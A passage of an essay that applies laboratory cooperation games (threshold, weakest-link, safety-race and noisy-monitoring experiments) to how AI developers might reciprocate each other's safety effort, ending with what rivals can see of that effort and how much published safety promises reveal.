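With so few groups, chance could easily explain the difference between five successes and two. The evidence that pledges helped unequal groups is somewhat stronger, but it is also not statistically significant at the usual level.

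In unequal groups that succeeded, rich players gave an average of 3.17 euros in the first round where they could choose how much to give, compared with 2.06 euros in unequal groups that failed. By the end, rich and poor players in the successful groups had each paid about 20 euros, including what the computer had taken. In the failed groups, the poor had paid 18 euros and the rich 13. Afterwards, 90 percent of the poor players agreed that the rich should contribute more, compared with 62 percent of the rich players.

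Five of the ten equal groups without pledges succeeded, compared with only one of Milinski's ten groups at the same risk. The forced start may explain the difference. Once players had given up 6 of their 40 euros, they could expect to keep 17 on average if they contributed nothing more, but were sure of 20 if everyone contributed the rest of their share. An early step that nobody can reverse may make it worthwhile for everyone to continue.

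Inequality does not always prevent success. In 26 of the Barcelona games, players started with unequal amounts, from 20 to 60 euros, and every group reached the target. The richest players gave the most, about 28 euros on average, but this was 47 percent of their money, while the poorest gave 71 percent of theirs. Vicens and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which cooperation fell when the rich players were less exposed to the risk. This is discouraging for AI safety if the states with the most influence over AI development also expect to cope best with an accident.

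Pledges seem to work when players benefit from keeping them. All the groups in Barrett and Dannenberg's experiment could exchange pledges, but these did not prevent the loss in groups with a wide range of possible thresholds, and where the range was widest, most players gave less than they had promised. Communication may also affect people differently. *Communicating sentiment and outlook reverses inaction against collective risks* reports that it helped cooperative players persevere when their group had fallen behind, but had no effect on free riders. Pledges by AI developers are therefore most likely to hold when each developer would want to keep its promise as long as the others kept theirs.

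### The weakest-link game

In all these games, one player's contribution can make up for another's. This is impossible in a weakest-link game, where everyone's benefit depends on the lowest effort in the group, just as a chain of mountaineers can move only as fast as its slowest member.

The classic experiment is by van Huyck, Battalio and Beil (1990), in *Tacit Coordination Games, Strategic Uncertainty, and Coordination Failure*, and Crawford (1991), in *An “Evolutionary” Interpretation of Van Huyck, Battalio, and Beil’s Experimental Results*, gives a detailed account of it. Players simultaneously chose an effort from 1 to 7, without talking to each other, and earned:

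earnings in dollars = 0.60 + 0.20 × lowest effort in the group − 0.10 × own effort

| Own effort | Earnings if the group's lowest effort is 7 | If it is 4 | If it is 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 1.30 | 0.70 | 0.10 |
| 4 | – | 1.00 | 0.40 |
| 1 | – | – | 0.70 |

A player always earns the most by matching the lowest effort among the others. When everyone else makes the maximum effort, there is no incentive to free ride, because a player who does less lowers their own earnings as well as the group's. Everyone choosing an effort of 7 is stable and gives each player the highest earnings. Everyone choosing 1 is also stable, though each player then earns 60 cents less.

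In groups of 14 to 16, players' efforts varied widely at first but fell quickly, and within ten rounds 72 percent had chosen the lowest effort. When pairs stayed together, 90 percent of players reached the highest effort within seven rounds, but effort showed no clear trend when pairs changed every round.

Group size matters so much because a player who chooses 7 needs all the others to do the same. If you expect each of them to choose either 7 or 1, choosing 7 pays only if the chance that they all choose 7 is above one half. That requires just over 50 percent confidence in a single partner, but more than 95 percent confidence in each of 15 others who decide independently. A player in a fixed pair can also lead by example. Choosing 7 while the partner is still at 1 costs 60 cents for that round, which the leader earns back in the next round if the partner follows. In a large group, all 15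 others would have to follow for the leader to earn it back.

Misunderstanding probably did not cause the collapse. When the experimenters made effort free, 96 percent of the players in large groups chose the highest effort by the fifth round. When effort became costly again, 84 percent of them dropped to the lowest within five rounds. They evidently understood the payoffs but did not trust everyone in the group to choose the highest effort, even after a run of good rounds.

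### Which form AI safety takes

AI safety includes several kinds of accident, and they do not all depend on developers' efforts in the same way.

Several companies sell AI assistants that write software for banks and hospitals, and some of the code contains flaws that let criminals in. Each company's testing works whether or not its rival tests, so the efforts add up as in the standard game. If one company's extra testing prevents 100 break-ins a year and its rival's prevents 60, there are 160 fewer in total. However, most of the benefit goes to each company's own customers, and rivals gain only indirectly, through greater public trust in AI. Where that indirect gain is worth something, even weak reciprocity helps, because any extra testing prevents some break-ins.

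Misuse is closer to the weakest-link game. Suppose someone wants help making a biological weapon. Five developers have trained their models to refuse, but a sixth offers an equally capable model that complies. The attacker needs only the sixth model, so extra effort by the other five developers does little to stop the attack. That effort still helps a little, because some attackers won't know which model to use or won't have access to it. But the risk depends mainly on the least careful developer whose model is capable enough to help.

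In this case, a careful developer that makes its safeguards stricter gives its rivals little to reciprocate. The outcome depends on whether the least careful developer catches up. Under the laboratory payoffs, a developer with five rivals would need to be about 87 percent confident in each of them before making a full effort, and one with 11 rivals would need to be about 94 percent confident. Every new company that can build such a model therefore makes cooperation harder to sustain. Real developers can talk and have years to build trust, whereas the players in the large groups could do neither.

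The payoffs in the laboratory game also favored cooperation, since each player gained 20 cents for every 10 cents that a higher common effort cost them. If a developer would gain only 5 cents, it would do best to make the lowest effort even if it were certain that all the others were making the highest, so reassuring it about its rivals would not change its choice.

The research needed to control a system more capable than its developers resembles a threshold game. A method that works on today's models but fails on that system might be as useless as a sea wall that is too low. Developers could pool their research to reach the threshold, but nobody knows how much research that would take, and experts disagree about whether the danger is real.

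Suppose the solution takes between 2,000 and 12,000 researcher-years at $1 million each, with all amounts in that range equally likely. Once the total is within the range, each further researcher-year lowers the chance of disaster by one in 10,000. Ignoring any other benefit, a developer gains from funding that year only if the disaster would cost it more than $10 billion. A developer that was certain of the danger and had $100 billion to lose should therefore pay, whatever it thought of its rivals. If the same developer saw only a 5 percent chance that the danger was real, its expected loss would be $5 billion, and it should not pay. The wide range of estimates rules out cooperation when developers also doubt the danger or count only a small part of the loss as their own, but not by itself.

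Reciprocity would also look different here. A selfish developer that expected the others to fall just short would do more research when they did less, to fill the gap. An observer who expected matching might wrongly conclude that developers were ignoring each other. If developers came to believe that the problem was solved, they would cut back together, as the players in Barcelona stopped paying once their target was safe. With an uncertain threshold, they could cut back too early.

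Even a successful method would protect people only if everyone who built such a system used it. Finding the method may be a threshold problem, or may take only a single breakthrough that others can copy, but applying it is a weakest-link problem. The worst accidents, in which one failure is enough to harm everyone, therefore depend on the least careful developer. The standard game describes these accidents poorly, so the second of the four premises holds mainly for smaller accidents whose damage adds up.

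When overall safety depends mostly on the least careful developer, a careful developer may achieve more by making safety easier for the others than by exceeding their standards. It could publish its tests, share methods for making models refuse dangerous requests, or lend engineers to a smaller company. In Tavoni's successful groups, the rich players likewise contributed more early on, which made it worthwhile for the poor players to contribute.

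## When the players are also in a race

In the games described so far, nobody earned more simply by finishing ahead of the others, but companies often do. If the first company to release a product takes most of the market, a rival's delay is also a chance to get ahead.

To see what difference this makes, suppose the experimenter adds a bonus to the standard public goods game: 20 tokens for the player with the highest earnings, split equally if there is a tie. If all four players contribute everything, each earns 32 tokens plus a quarter of the bonus, which makes 37. A player who holds back a single token earns 32.6 while the others earn 31.6, so that player takes the whole bonus and ends with 52.6. The bonus raises the player's gain from holding back that token from 0.6 to 15.6.

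The bonus also works against one likely motive for matching, the dislike of being ahead of others, because it pays players for getting ahead.

Tournament experiments, in which pay depends on rank, have focused more on risk-taking than on contributions to a shared benefit. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) reviews some of these experiments and reports that people often took bigger risks when they were otherwise unlikely to win, or when the winner took more of the reward. The paper's own experiment studies rank and safety together.

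### A race with a prize of 100

Fernández Domingos and Han paired people online and told them that each represented a company in a technological race. In each round, both players chose Safe or Unsafe development at the same time, then saw each other's choice. Safe moved a player forward by 1 step and Unsafe by 1.5. The race lasted at least five rounds. From the fifth on, each round had a 20 percent chance of being the last, so the expected length was nine rounds.

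Each round also paid a small amount:

| | Rival chooses Safe | Rival chooses Unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Player chooses Safe | 1 | 0.6 |
| Player chooses Unsafe | 2.4 | 2 |

The player who had advanced further at the end won a prize of 100 units, worth £2. If they tied, each got 50.

Only players who won or tied risked a setback, which wiped out everything they had earned in the race. The probability of a setback was the share of rounds in which the player had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by 10, 60 or 90 percent, depending on the version. In the 90 percent version, a winner who had chosen Unsafe in a third of the rounds had a 30 percent chance of losing everything. A player who finished behind got no prize but kept their earnings from the rounds.

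Suppose the race lasts nine rounds. If both players always choose Safe, they tie, and each earns 9 + 50 = 59 units at no risk. If one of them chooses Unsafe once, that player finishes half a step ahead and earns 8 + 2.4 + 100 = 110.4 units. Even when the maximum risk of a setback is at its highest, 90 percent, one Unsafe choice in nine carries only a ninth of that risk, or 10 percent, so the player can expect about 99 units. The rival who always chose Safe ends up with 8.6.

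| Player | Rival | Player's expected earnings, 10% maximum | 60% maximum | 90% maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always Safe | Always Safe | 59 | 59 | 59 |
| Unsafe once | Always Safe | 109.2 | 103.0 | 99.4 |
| Always Unsafe | Always Safe | 109.4 | 48.6 | 12.2 |
| Always Unsafe | Always Unsafe | 61.2 | 27.2 | 6.8 |
| Always Safe | Always Unsafe | 5.4 | 5.4 | 5.4 |

A player gains more from an Unsafe round when the rival is careful, whereas the gain from holding back a token in the standard public goods game doesn't depend on what others do. With the 90 percent maximum, choosing Unsafe once gains a player about 40 units against someone who is always Safe, but only 1.4 against someone who is always Unsafe, because the player still finishes behind.

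A selfish player also has good reason to copy a rival's Unsafe round. Someone who stays Safe after one such round can expect 8.6 units. Choosing Unsafe once restores the tie and raises the expected payoff to 54 units with the 90 percent maximum. Choosing Unsafe twice wins the race and raises the payoff to 89. So players who answer Unsafe with Unsafe may be reciprocating or may only want the prize.

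### What the participants did

Fernández Domingos and Han recruited 471 people, of whom 340 finished the experiment. The main analysis covers 2,888 decisions made by 338 people from the second round onwards. On average, they chose Unsafe 58 percent of the time.

The researchers registered their predictions before collecting data, and neither of the main ones held up. They expected people to choose Safe more often with a 90 percent maximum than with a 60 percent one, but people chose Unsafe about 56 percent of the time in both versions. At that rate, a winner in the 90 percent version had about an even chance of losing everything. The researchers also expected people's general taste for risk, measured by which of six gambles they picked, to predict how often they chose Unsafe, but it did not.

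The researchers added the 10 percent version after seeing the first results. People chose Unsafe somewhat more often in it, 64 percent of the time. (One caption in the paper has this reversed, but the paper's summary figures do not support the caption.) The comparison is not clean, because the added version ran later and drew 69 percent of its participants from South Africa, compared with 23 and 43 percent in the other two. The difference was no longer significant once the analysis controlled for such characteristics. The 10 percent version also hardly poses a dilemma, since two players who always choose Unsafe earn slightly more than two who always choose Safe. Always choosing Safe earns them more only when the maximum is above about 13 percent.

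The paper's main findings come from an exploratory analysis, in which the researchers looked for patterns after seeing the data. Players were more likely to choose Unsafe if their rival had just done so. For players who had chosen Safe in the previous round and were neither ahead nor behind, the estimated coefficient is 0.607, so their odds of choosing Unsafe were about 1.8 times as high if their rival had just chosen it. For example, a 50 percent chance of choosing Unsafe would become about 65 percent.

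The same estimate means that players were more likely to choose Safe after a round in which their rival chose it. In this they resembled the conditional cooperators of the public goods game, and a careful player encouraged some caution in the rival.

The estimated strength of this influence depends on the statistical model. In the preregistered type of analysis, the coefficient is only 0.282, which means odds about 1.3 times as high, and it narrowly misses statistical significance. That model allows each pair to have its own general level of Unsafe play, which may hide part of a real response. If one player's early Unsafe rounds make both players careless for the rest of the race, their carelessness can show up in the model as a feature of the pair.

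The evidence that falling behind made people less careful is weaker than the paper's title suggests. When both players had chosen Safe in the previous round, the odds of choosing Unsafe were about 1.3 times higher for each full step a player was behind. This result just reaches significance, and it doesn't if the model leaves out the player's first-round choice. Among players who had just chosen Unsafe, the estimated chance of choosing it again was slightly higher for those who were ahead. A simpler model, which assumes that position has the same effect whatever the players just did, shows no sign that players who were behind chose Unsafe more often.

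### Retaliating or catching up

Fernández Domingos and Han caution that these associations do not show what caused a player's choice. Each choice depends on everything that has happened in the race so far. A rival's Unsafe round also puts a careful player half a step behind, so it is hard to tell whether the player is reacting to the rival's conduct or to falling behind.

Every pair in the experiment competed for the prize, so the experiment cannot show that racing made people less careful. A follow-up could add a comparison group that makes the same choices but in which each player receives 50 units regardless of progress. If those players copied each other's Unsafe rounds just as often, they could not be doing it to catch up.

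The experiment also leaves out the shared danger that makes AI safety a common problem. A setback hurts only the player who suffers it, and only a player who wins or ties can suffer one. When the maximum risk of a setback is 90 percent, this makes losing attractive. If both players always choose Unsafe, each can expect 6.8 units. If one of them chooses Safe once, that player falls half a step behind and is sure of 16.6. If the winner's setback wiped out both players' earnings, the loser could expect only 1.7. Similarly, letting a reckless competitor win would not protect a company from a disaster that harms everyone.

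Even if the danger were shared, players would still be tempted to get ahead. A player who chose Unsafe once against a careful rival would still expect 99 units, but would now also expose the rival to a 10 percent risk. People who care about their rival might hold back for that reason, but the experiment did not test this.

Fernández Domingos and Han acknowledge that their race was short and much simpler than real competition, which involves more companies, regulators and reputations. It also had only one prize, so a player who lost had no later race in which to recover.

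To explain the results, they simulated a population in which people tend to adopt strategies that earn more. The strategy of always choosing Safe never lasted, because a player who opened with Unsafe and then copied the rival could finish half a step ahead. With the 90 percent maximum, the most successful strategy was to start with Safe and then copy the rival. But when simulated players reliably adopted higher-earning strategies, the model predicted almost no Unsafe play in that version, whereas the real participants chose Unsafe more than half the time. The model matched the participants' choices only when earnings had little influence on which strategies players adopted, so the match only weakly supports the model's explanation.

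### When victory is far away

The experiment is based on a model that Han, Pereira and colleagues (2019) used in *Modelling the Safety and Surveillance of the AI Race* to study how the distance to the finish affects reciprocity. Two companies compete for a prize of 10,000 and also earn money in each round. If nobody detects Unsafe work, the amounts per round are the same as in the experiment. An Unsafe company moves 1.5 times as fast as a Safe one but may suffer a disaster that wipes out its earnings. Some companies are always Safe and others always Unsafe. The rest are conditional, starting with Safe and then copying the rival's previous choice.

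If the race takes 100 rounds, the prize is worth 100 per round, far more than a company can earn from the market. A conditional company that meets an Unsafe one falls behind in the first round and never catches up, because both move at the same speed afterwards. Its retaliation reduces the rival's market earnings but cannot stop the rival from winning the prize. Conditional companies therefore do no better against Unsafe ones than companies that are always Safe.

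We can work out how likely a disaster must be for Safe companies to do better. Suppose a company is equally likely to meet a Safe or an Unsafe rival, and count the prize as 1. A Safe company gets 0.5 against another Safe one and nothing against an Unsafe one, for a total of 0.5. The model measures earnings per round, so an Unsafe company, which finishes in two thirds of the time, gets 1.5 against a Safe rival and 0.75 against an Unsafe one. Its total is 2.25 times the probability that no disaster occurs. Safe therefore does better only if:

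probability of disaster > 1 − 0.5 / 2.25 ≈ 78 percent

Once the risk exceeds 33 percent, companies are better off all being Safe than all being Unsafe. But between 33 and 78 percent, Unsafe strategies tend to spread anyway. In a simulation with a 75 percent risk, companies used the always-Unsafe strategy 81 percent of the time. The risk above which Safe does better rises with more competitors, reaching 94 percent with five companies instead of two.

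If the race takes a million rounds, the prize is worth only 0.01 per round, and nearly all earnings come from the market. It no longer matters that a conditional company falls behind in the first round. By copying an Unsafe rival, it also stops that rival from earning 2.4 per round at its expense. Companies that are always Safe do better than Unsafe ones when the risk of disaster is above 64 percent, while conditional companies do better than Unsafe ones when it is above only 25 percent. In simulations of this longer race with a 75 percent risk, Unsafe companies made up only 13 to 20 percent of the population.

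The 25 percent figure is too favourable to reciprocity. When a conditional company meets an Unsafe one, it chooses Unsafe in almost every round, but the model's payoffs leave out its risk of disaster. If it ran the same risk as its rival, the threshold would be 50 percent, which is still below the 64 percent needed by companies that are always Safe. Above 50 percent, companies are also better off if all are Safe than if all are Unsafe. In a long race, reciprocity could therefore still sustain safety where safety benefits the companies.

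Han and colleagues conclude that reciprocity can work in a distant race even when Unsafe work is hard to monitor. But in their model, monitoring determines only whether outsiders discover a company's Unsafe work and stop using its product. The conditional companies always know what their rival did in the previous round.

The experiment resembles the short race, since the prize was worth about 11 units per round on average and a round paid at most 2.4. It therefore does not test the more hopeful half of the model. Its participants did respond to each other, which is compatible with the model, where conditional companies also respond in short races but do not make them safer.

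Companies' beliefs about the distance matter as much as the distance itself. Han and colleagues warn that announcing that human-level AI is imminent could speed up the race and lead companies to take fewer precautions. The journal article on their model, *To Regulate or Not* (2020), adds that believing in a race can create one even if there wasn't one before.

Askell and colleagues point out that AI development could also be a perpetual race, in which companies try to stay ahead without ever winning for good. It would then be more like the long race in the model, because no single lead would be worth everything. But they note that companies in a close contest would still have a reason to hurry, and that in perpetual races one company tends to end up firmly in the lead.

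### What would make caution pay

Askell and colleagues list five conditions that make companies more likely to cooperate on safety. We can put a number on each using the race game with a 60 percent maximum, if we suppose that players must choose either Safe or Unsafe for all nine rounds.

| Condition | Meaning | In the race game |
|---|---|---|
| High trust | The rival will probably be careful | Probability *p* |
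| Shared upside | Both do well if both are careful | 59 each |
| Low exposure | Being careful alone costs little | 5.4 for the careful player |
| Low advantage | Being careless alone gains little | 48.6 for the careless player |
| Shared downside | Both do badly if neither is careful | 27.2 each |

A player can then expect 59*p* + 5.4(1 − *p*) from being Safe and 48.6*p* + 27.2(1 − *p*) from being Unsafe, so Safe is better if *p* is above about 68 percent. Confidence in the other player can therefore make cooperation profitable, which it cannot do in the standard public goods game. A *p* of 3 percent is enough when the maximum is 90 percent, because always choosing Unsafe is so dangerous, but no value of *p* is enough when the maximum is 10 percent.

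This calculation leaves out the most tempting option, being slightly less careful than the rival. With a 60 percent maximum, a player who is certain that the rival will always be Safe can expect 103 units from playing Unsafe once, compared with 59 from never doing so. Trust is no longer enough to keep players Safe, because a small lapse is enough to win the whole prize. Askell and colleagues acknowledge that real companies can cooperate to varying degrees, but they treat cooperation as all or nothing, which leaves out much of the problem in a close race.

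Changing the payoffs could remove the temptation. With the same 60 percent maximum, a single Unsafe round against a careful rival would stop being worthwhile if the winner's share of the 100 units fell below about 53 and the loser received the rest. An expected fine of about 45 units for that round would have the same effect. Askell and colleagues argue similarly that drug companies, which also gain from reaching the market early, do not compete by neglecting safety because regulation, liability and customers' reactions make unsafe products expensive.

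A wide lead could also help. A company that is several steps ahead late in the race can be careful with little risk of losing, and its rival gains little from an Unsafe round. Askell and colleagues therefore expect cooperation to be hardest when the leading companies are close together. They cite OpenAI's 2018 commitment to stop competing with a safety-conscious project, and assist it instead, if that project came close to building human-level general AI first. OpenAI would then no longer have a reason to overtake it.

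Askell and colleagues also recommend some forgiveness, because a single misunderstanding can otherwise lead to growing distrust. In ordinary repeated games, a player loses little by overlooking one lapse. In the race with a 90 percent maximum, a player who overlooks a rival's single Unsafe round can expect 8.6 units, compared with 54 for playing one Unsafe round in return. If a lead is worth that much, even a company that thinks its rival made an honest mistake may feel it has to respond.

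## What players must see of each other's effort

Players in most of these games learned exactly what the others had contributed as soon as everyone had decided. AI developers seldom know that much about each other. Some experimenters have introduced errors, so that a player who sees a low contribution cannot be sure the other player meant to give little.

### When a defection may be an accident

Fudenberg, Rand and Dreber (2012), in *Slow to Anger and Fast to Forgive*, had 384 people at Harvard play a repeated prisoner's dilemma. Cooperating cost a player 2 points and gave the partner 3, 4, 5 or 8 points, depending on the version. After each round, the game continued with a probability of seven in eight, so pairs played about eight rounds. In most versions, the computer reversed one move in eight at random. Players learned when it had reversed their own move, but not when it had reversed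 their partner's.

Such errors lower the scores of players who use tit-for-tat. If the computer turns one player's cooperation into a defection, the partner defects in the next round while the first player cooperates, and they keep swapping roles until another error interrupts the cycle. When cooperation gives the partner 8 points, each player earns an average of 3 points per round in this cycle, compared with 6 if both cooperate.

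Few people played that way. The most common cooperative strategies were to respond only after two or three bad rounds in a row. A partner who always means to cooperate has a one-in-eight chance of appearing to defect in any given round, but only a 1-in-64 chance of appearing to defect in two given consecutive rounds. But a player who waits for two defections in a row never responds to someone who defects every other round.

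Fudenberg and colleagues varied the error rate in the version with the highest benefit:

| Moves reversed by the computer | Cooperation overall | Cooperation right after a partner's first defection | Return to cooperation after punishing |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 78% | 42% | 19% |
| 1 in 16 | 82% | 77% | 47% |
| 1 in 8 | 59% | 66% | 32% |

Occasional errors did no measurable harm because players became more patient, but more frequent errors reduced cooperation. When cooperating gave the partner only 3 points, people cooperated 32 percent of the time, and those who always defected earned the most. FORRT's *Slow to Anger and Fast to Forgive*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, lists one repeat of the experiment, from 2016, which succeeded.

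Fudenberg and colleagues think their players were patient mainly because patience earned them more, so a company interested only in profit might be patient too. But the players risked little by being patient, unlike companies in a close race.

### Fines based on unreliable information

Patience is harder to maintain when players can fine each other. Ambrus and Greiner (2011), in *Imperfect public monitoring with costly punishment*, put 339 students in Sydney into fixed groups of three for 50 rounds. In each round, a player either kept 20 tokens or contributed them all, at a marginal return of 0.5. In half of the groups, every contribution had a 10 percent chance of appearing to the others as no contribution, but a failure to contribute never appeared as a contribution. Players in some groups could not punish, while those in other groups could remove either 3 or 6 points for each point they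 spent, depending on the group.

| | Average contribution, accurate records | With errors | Average earnings, accurate records | With errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No punishment | 5.6 | 4.0 | 22.8 | 22.0 |
| Regular punishment | 12.4 | 9.6 | 23.7 | 19.1 |
| Strong punishment | 17.6 | 16.0 | 25.5 | 23.5 |

With errors, groups that used regular punishment contributed more than twice as much as groups without it but earned less. They averaged 19.1 points per round, less than the 20 they would have earned by contributing nothing and not punishing each other. Their earnings were significantly lower than those of groups that could not punish in the paper's regression analysis, but not in a simpler comparison of group averages. Strong punishment raised contributions enough to cover its cost, and left groups about as well off as those without punishment.

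Players who were fined after contributing were less likely to contribute in the next round, even when the record had been wrong. Players with a wrong record reacted less strongly than other fined contributors.

Records of no contribution are also more likely to be wrong when players contribute more often. In the groups with errors and regular punishment, players contributed 48 percent of the time, and about 8 percent of these records were wrong. With strong punishment, they contributed 80 percent of the time, and about 29 percent were wrong. If all three players contributed in every round, the group would still see about 15 false records of no contribution over 50 rounds.

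Players do not seem to punish less when their information gets worse. Grechenig, Nicklisch and Thöni (2010), in *Punishment Despite Reasonable Doubt*, had 192 people in Bonn play ten rounds of the standard game in fixed groups. Each player received a separate report of what each of the others had contributed. The reports were always right in some groups, right 90 percent of the time in others, and right half the time in the rest. A wrong report showed a random amount. Grechenig and colleagues expected less punishment where reports were less reliable, but found more. Players fined someone 13 percent of the time when reports were always right, 18 percent when they were right 90 percent of the time, and 25 percent when they were right half the time.

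| | Average contribution, out of 20 tokens | Share of possible gains achieved, rounds 6 to 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Punishment, reports always right | 16.8 | 69% |
| Punishment, reports right 90% of the time | 16.4 | 44% |
| Punishment, reports right 50% of the time | 11.3 | 8% |
| No punishment, reports right 50% of the time | 8.8 | 34% |
| No punishment, reports always right | 9.2 | 37% |

When one report in ten was wrong, contributions hardly changed, but players spent so much on fines that they did little better in the later rounds than groups that could not punish. When half the reports were wrong, the option to punish left groups much worse off.

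Changing who decides on punishment may help. Ambrus and Greiner (2015), in *Democratic Punishment in Public Good Games with Perfect and Imperfect Observability*, found that groups cooperated more and earned more when they punished by majority vote, with or without errors in what players saw, mainly because voting curbed antisocial punishment. But Fischer and colleagues (2016), in *Monopolizing sanctioning power under noise eliminates perverse punishment*, found that concentrating the power to punish stopped the punishment of contributors but did not raise cooperation. An authority that sees no more than the players do still cannot tell whom to fine. The random inspections described earlier would work because an inspector finds out what a company has actually done.

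### Totals, earnings and averages

Without punishment, wrong reports made almost no difference to contributions in Bonn, which averaged 8.8 tokens with them and 9.2 without them. Players could still work out the group's total from their own earnings, which they saw after each round. A player who kept 10 tokens and earned 26 had received 16 from the pot, which must therefore have held 40 tokens. The player had contributed 10 of these, so the other three had given 10 each on average. The wrong reports hid who had given what, but a player who wants to match the average does not need to know that. The result therefore does not show that conditional cooperators can do without accurate information.

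The form of the information can matter even when its content is the same. In *Contribution and Payoff Feedback in Public Good Experiments with Punishment*, Nikiforakis ran the standard game with punishment in groups of four at a British university. Some groups saw what each member had contributed, while others saw what each member had earned, from which they could calculate the contributions. Groups that saw contributions kept giving about half of their money, while those that saw earnings gave less after the second round. With only six groups of each kind, the difference in later rounds was barely significant. Nikiforakis (2010), in *Feedback, punishment and cooperation in public good experiments*, also found significantly less cooperation when players saw each other's earnings, and suggests that what players see influences the standard of contribution a group settles on. Contributions likewise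 fell faster in Burton-Chellew and Guérin's groups when players saw their own earnings.

AI developers mostly see the equivalent of each other's earnings. They can follow a rival's sales, users and test scores closely, but information about its safety effort arrives irregularly and is hard to compare. If developers react as these students did, they will compete on the results they can measure.

Outside the laboratory, telling people what others give seems to have a small effect. Every semester, students at the University of Zurich decide whether to pay into two funds that help other students. In *Social Comparisons and Pro-social Behavior*, Frey and Meier (2004) describe an experiment with 2,500 of them. Some read that 64 percent of students had contributed in the past, while others read that 46 percent had. Both figures were true but covered different periods. About 77 percent of those who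 read the higher figure contributed to at least one fund, compared with about 75 percent of those who read the lower one. Chance alone could produce a gap of that size. The evidence for conditional cooperation is stronger when the analysis accounts for each student's past decisions, and the response came mainly from students who had given in some semesters but not others.

These students learned about thousands of strangers, and no single student's payment made a noticeable difference to the funds. An AI developer with four or five serious rivals has more reason to care what each of them does.

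### Contributing first

A player can also try to influence the others by contributing before they decide. Güth, Levati and colleagues (2007) tested this in *Leading by example with and without exclusion power in voluntary contribution experiments*. One member of each group contributed first, and the others saw the amount before choosing their own. Groups with such a leader contributed more than groups in which everyone chose at once, especially if the leader could exclude members. But when groups had to choose their own leader, most failed to agree on one, even though groups with leaders earned more.

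A leader profits only if the others respond strongly enough. In the standard game, a leader who contributes one more token gets 0.4 back, plus another 0.4 for every token the three followers add, so the leader breaks even if each follower adds half a token. In Fischbacher and Gächter's tables, the average player added 0.425 tokens for each extra token from the others. If followers responded to a leader in the same way, the leader would get back 0.91 tokens for each one contributed. Leading would therefore be worthwhile only if the leader had at least a small wish to do their part or the followers were slightly more responsive.

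Followers may also respond to a leader's contribution because they learn something from it. In *Leading-by-example and signaling in voluntary contribution games*, Potters, Sefton and Vesterlund (2007) found that leading increased contributions when only the leader knew how much the shared project would return, but made no difference when everyone knew. The followers apparently inferred that the project was worth paying for, and were not simply returning a favour. A developer that holds back a model after finding a dangerous capability could influence its rivals in the same way, by giving them reason to think that their own models may have it too.

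### An illustration of hidden effort

A simple calculation shows how much hidden effort could matter. It is an illustration, not a finding from any experiment. Two developers each make some effort regardless of the other, which we can set at 1 unit, and add a fraction *k* of whatever effort they see the other make. If each sees only a share *v* of the other's effort, then:

own effort = 1 + *k* × *v* × other's effort

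Both settle at 1 / (1 − *kv*).

| Share of effort the other can see | Strong response (*k* = 0.9) | Weak response (*k* = 0.4) |
|---|---|---|
| All | 10 | 1.7 |
| Three quarters | 3.1 | 1.4 |
| Half | 1.8 | 1.25 |
| None | 1 | 1 |

When developers respond strongly to each other's effort, hiding half of that effort removes more than four fifths of the reciprocity, because each developer sees only part of an effort that was already reduced for the same reason. Hiding effort matters less when developers respond weakly, since there is little reciprocity to lose.

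The calculation assumes that developers count effort they cannot see as zero. A developer that knew it was seeing exactly half of its rivals' effort could double the amount it saw, and hiding effort would make no difference. In practice, developers do not know what share they see, and one that wants an excuse to do less can assume that its rivals are hiding very little.

### What rivals can see

Developers publish a good deal about safety, but most of it describes plans and results rather than how much effort went into them.

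| What a rival can see | What it can learn from this | What stays hidden |
|---|---|---|
| A published safety framework | Which tests and safeguards the company says it will use, and when | Whether staff have the time and authority to apply them |
| A system card, the report that accompanies a new model | The results of the tests the company chose to describe | Tests it did not run or did not report |
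| A report by outside evaluators | What independent testers found | Models and information the testers never received |
| An announced delay | That the release will come later than planned | What the company does with the extra time |

An AI company's rivals usually cannot see how many people it has working on safety, how much computing power they get, or what it does with unreleased models. Staff who change jobs take some of this knowledge with them, but others cannot check it. Anthropic and OpenAI have pledged to let outside evaluators work inside their companies, which could reveal more, depending on what the evaluators are allowed to publish.

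Some information reaches governments but not competitors. California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and a report on each new frontier model, but they send their assessments of catastrophic risk from models used inside the company to a state emergency office. Companies that signed the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI send full safety reports to the European Commission and need to publish only summaries, and only when this helps assess or reduce the risk. This information can help a regulator decide whom to investigate, but competitors cannot match each other's safety effort without seeing it.

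Effort can also look like neglect, as it did in Ambrus and Greiner's groups. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 but published its safety report about three weeks later. The company described the release as experimental and said it had already tested the model. During those weeks, a rival could not tell whether Google had run its usual tests but not yet reported them, or had tested less than usual. If rivals had responded by cutting their own tests, they might have been punishing a contributor.

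In the laboratory, the computer chose which contributions to hide, but a company makes that choice itself and has reason to publish its best results and favour work that outsiders notice. If it moves ten engineers from securing its internal systems to writing a longer system card, its visible effort rises while its real effort may fall. Rivals that match what they see would then copy the increase in visible effort, even if real effort had fallen.

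Companies sometimes have good reasons for secrecy. A detailed account of how a company stops its model from helping to make weapons could also help people get around the safeguards. Outside evaluators can partly solve this problem by confirming, without publishing the method, that a company ran a test. Rivals then have to trust the evaluators, who need enough access to notice what the company left out.

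### Promises and costs already paid

A published framework is largely a promise, which a careless company can make as easily as a careful one. Suppose that delaying a release for ten weeks of testing would cost a company $50 million in sales, and that the company would gain $30 million if its rival delayed too. If the rival responds to promises, a company that sees no value in testing can announce a delay, collect the $30 million and then release on schedule. If the rival waits until the ten weeks have passed, the same company would have to give up $50 million to gain $30 million, and would not delay. A company that values the testing itself at $25 million would still come out $5 million ahead by delaying, so the rival can infer from a completed delay that the company values testing.

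Promises of computing power can be hard to check. In July 2023 OpenAI said that over the next four years it would devote a fifth of the computing power it had already secured to research on controlling AI systems much more capable than people. In May 2024 *Fortune* reported, citing unnamed people familiar with the work, that the team doing this research had never received anything close to that share. A rival that made a similar commitment in response would have been reciprocating effort that, on this account, mostly did not take place, and it could not have learned this from anything OpenAI published.

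A promise is more informative when there is a penalty for breaking it. SB 53 forbids large developers to make materially false or misleading statements about how they are following their frameworks, so a company that publishes a framework takes on some legal risk. But the company can usually revise its framework before it has to keep a burdensome promise.

Sacrifices a company has already made can also mislead its rivals. A company may delay a model because the model performs badly or because the company lacks the computing power to serve customers, and then give safety as the reason. A rival that matches the delay would be reciprocating a safety effort that never happened. The rival can be more confident if the company reports what it tested during the delay and an outside evaluator confirms the results. Even then, the rival has to guess what the company will do for its next model.

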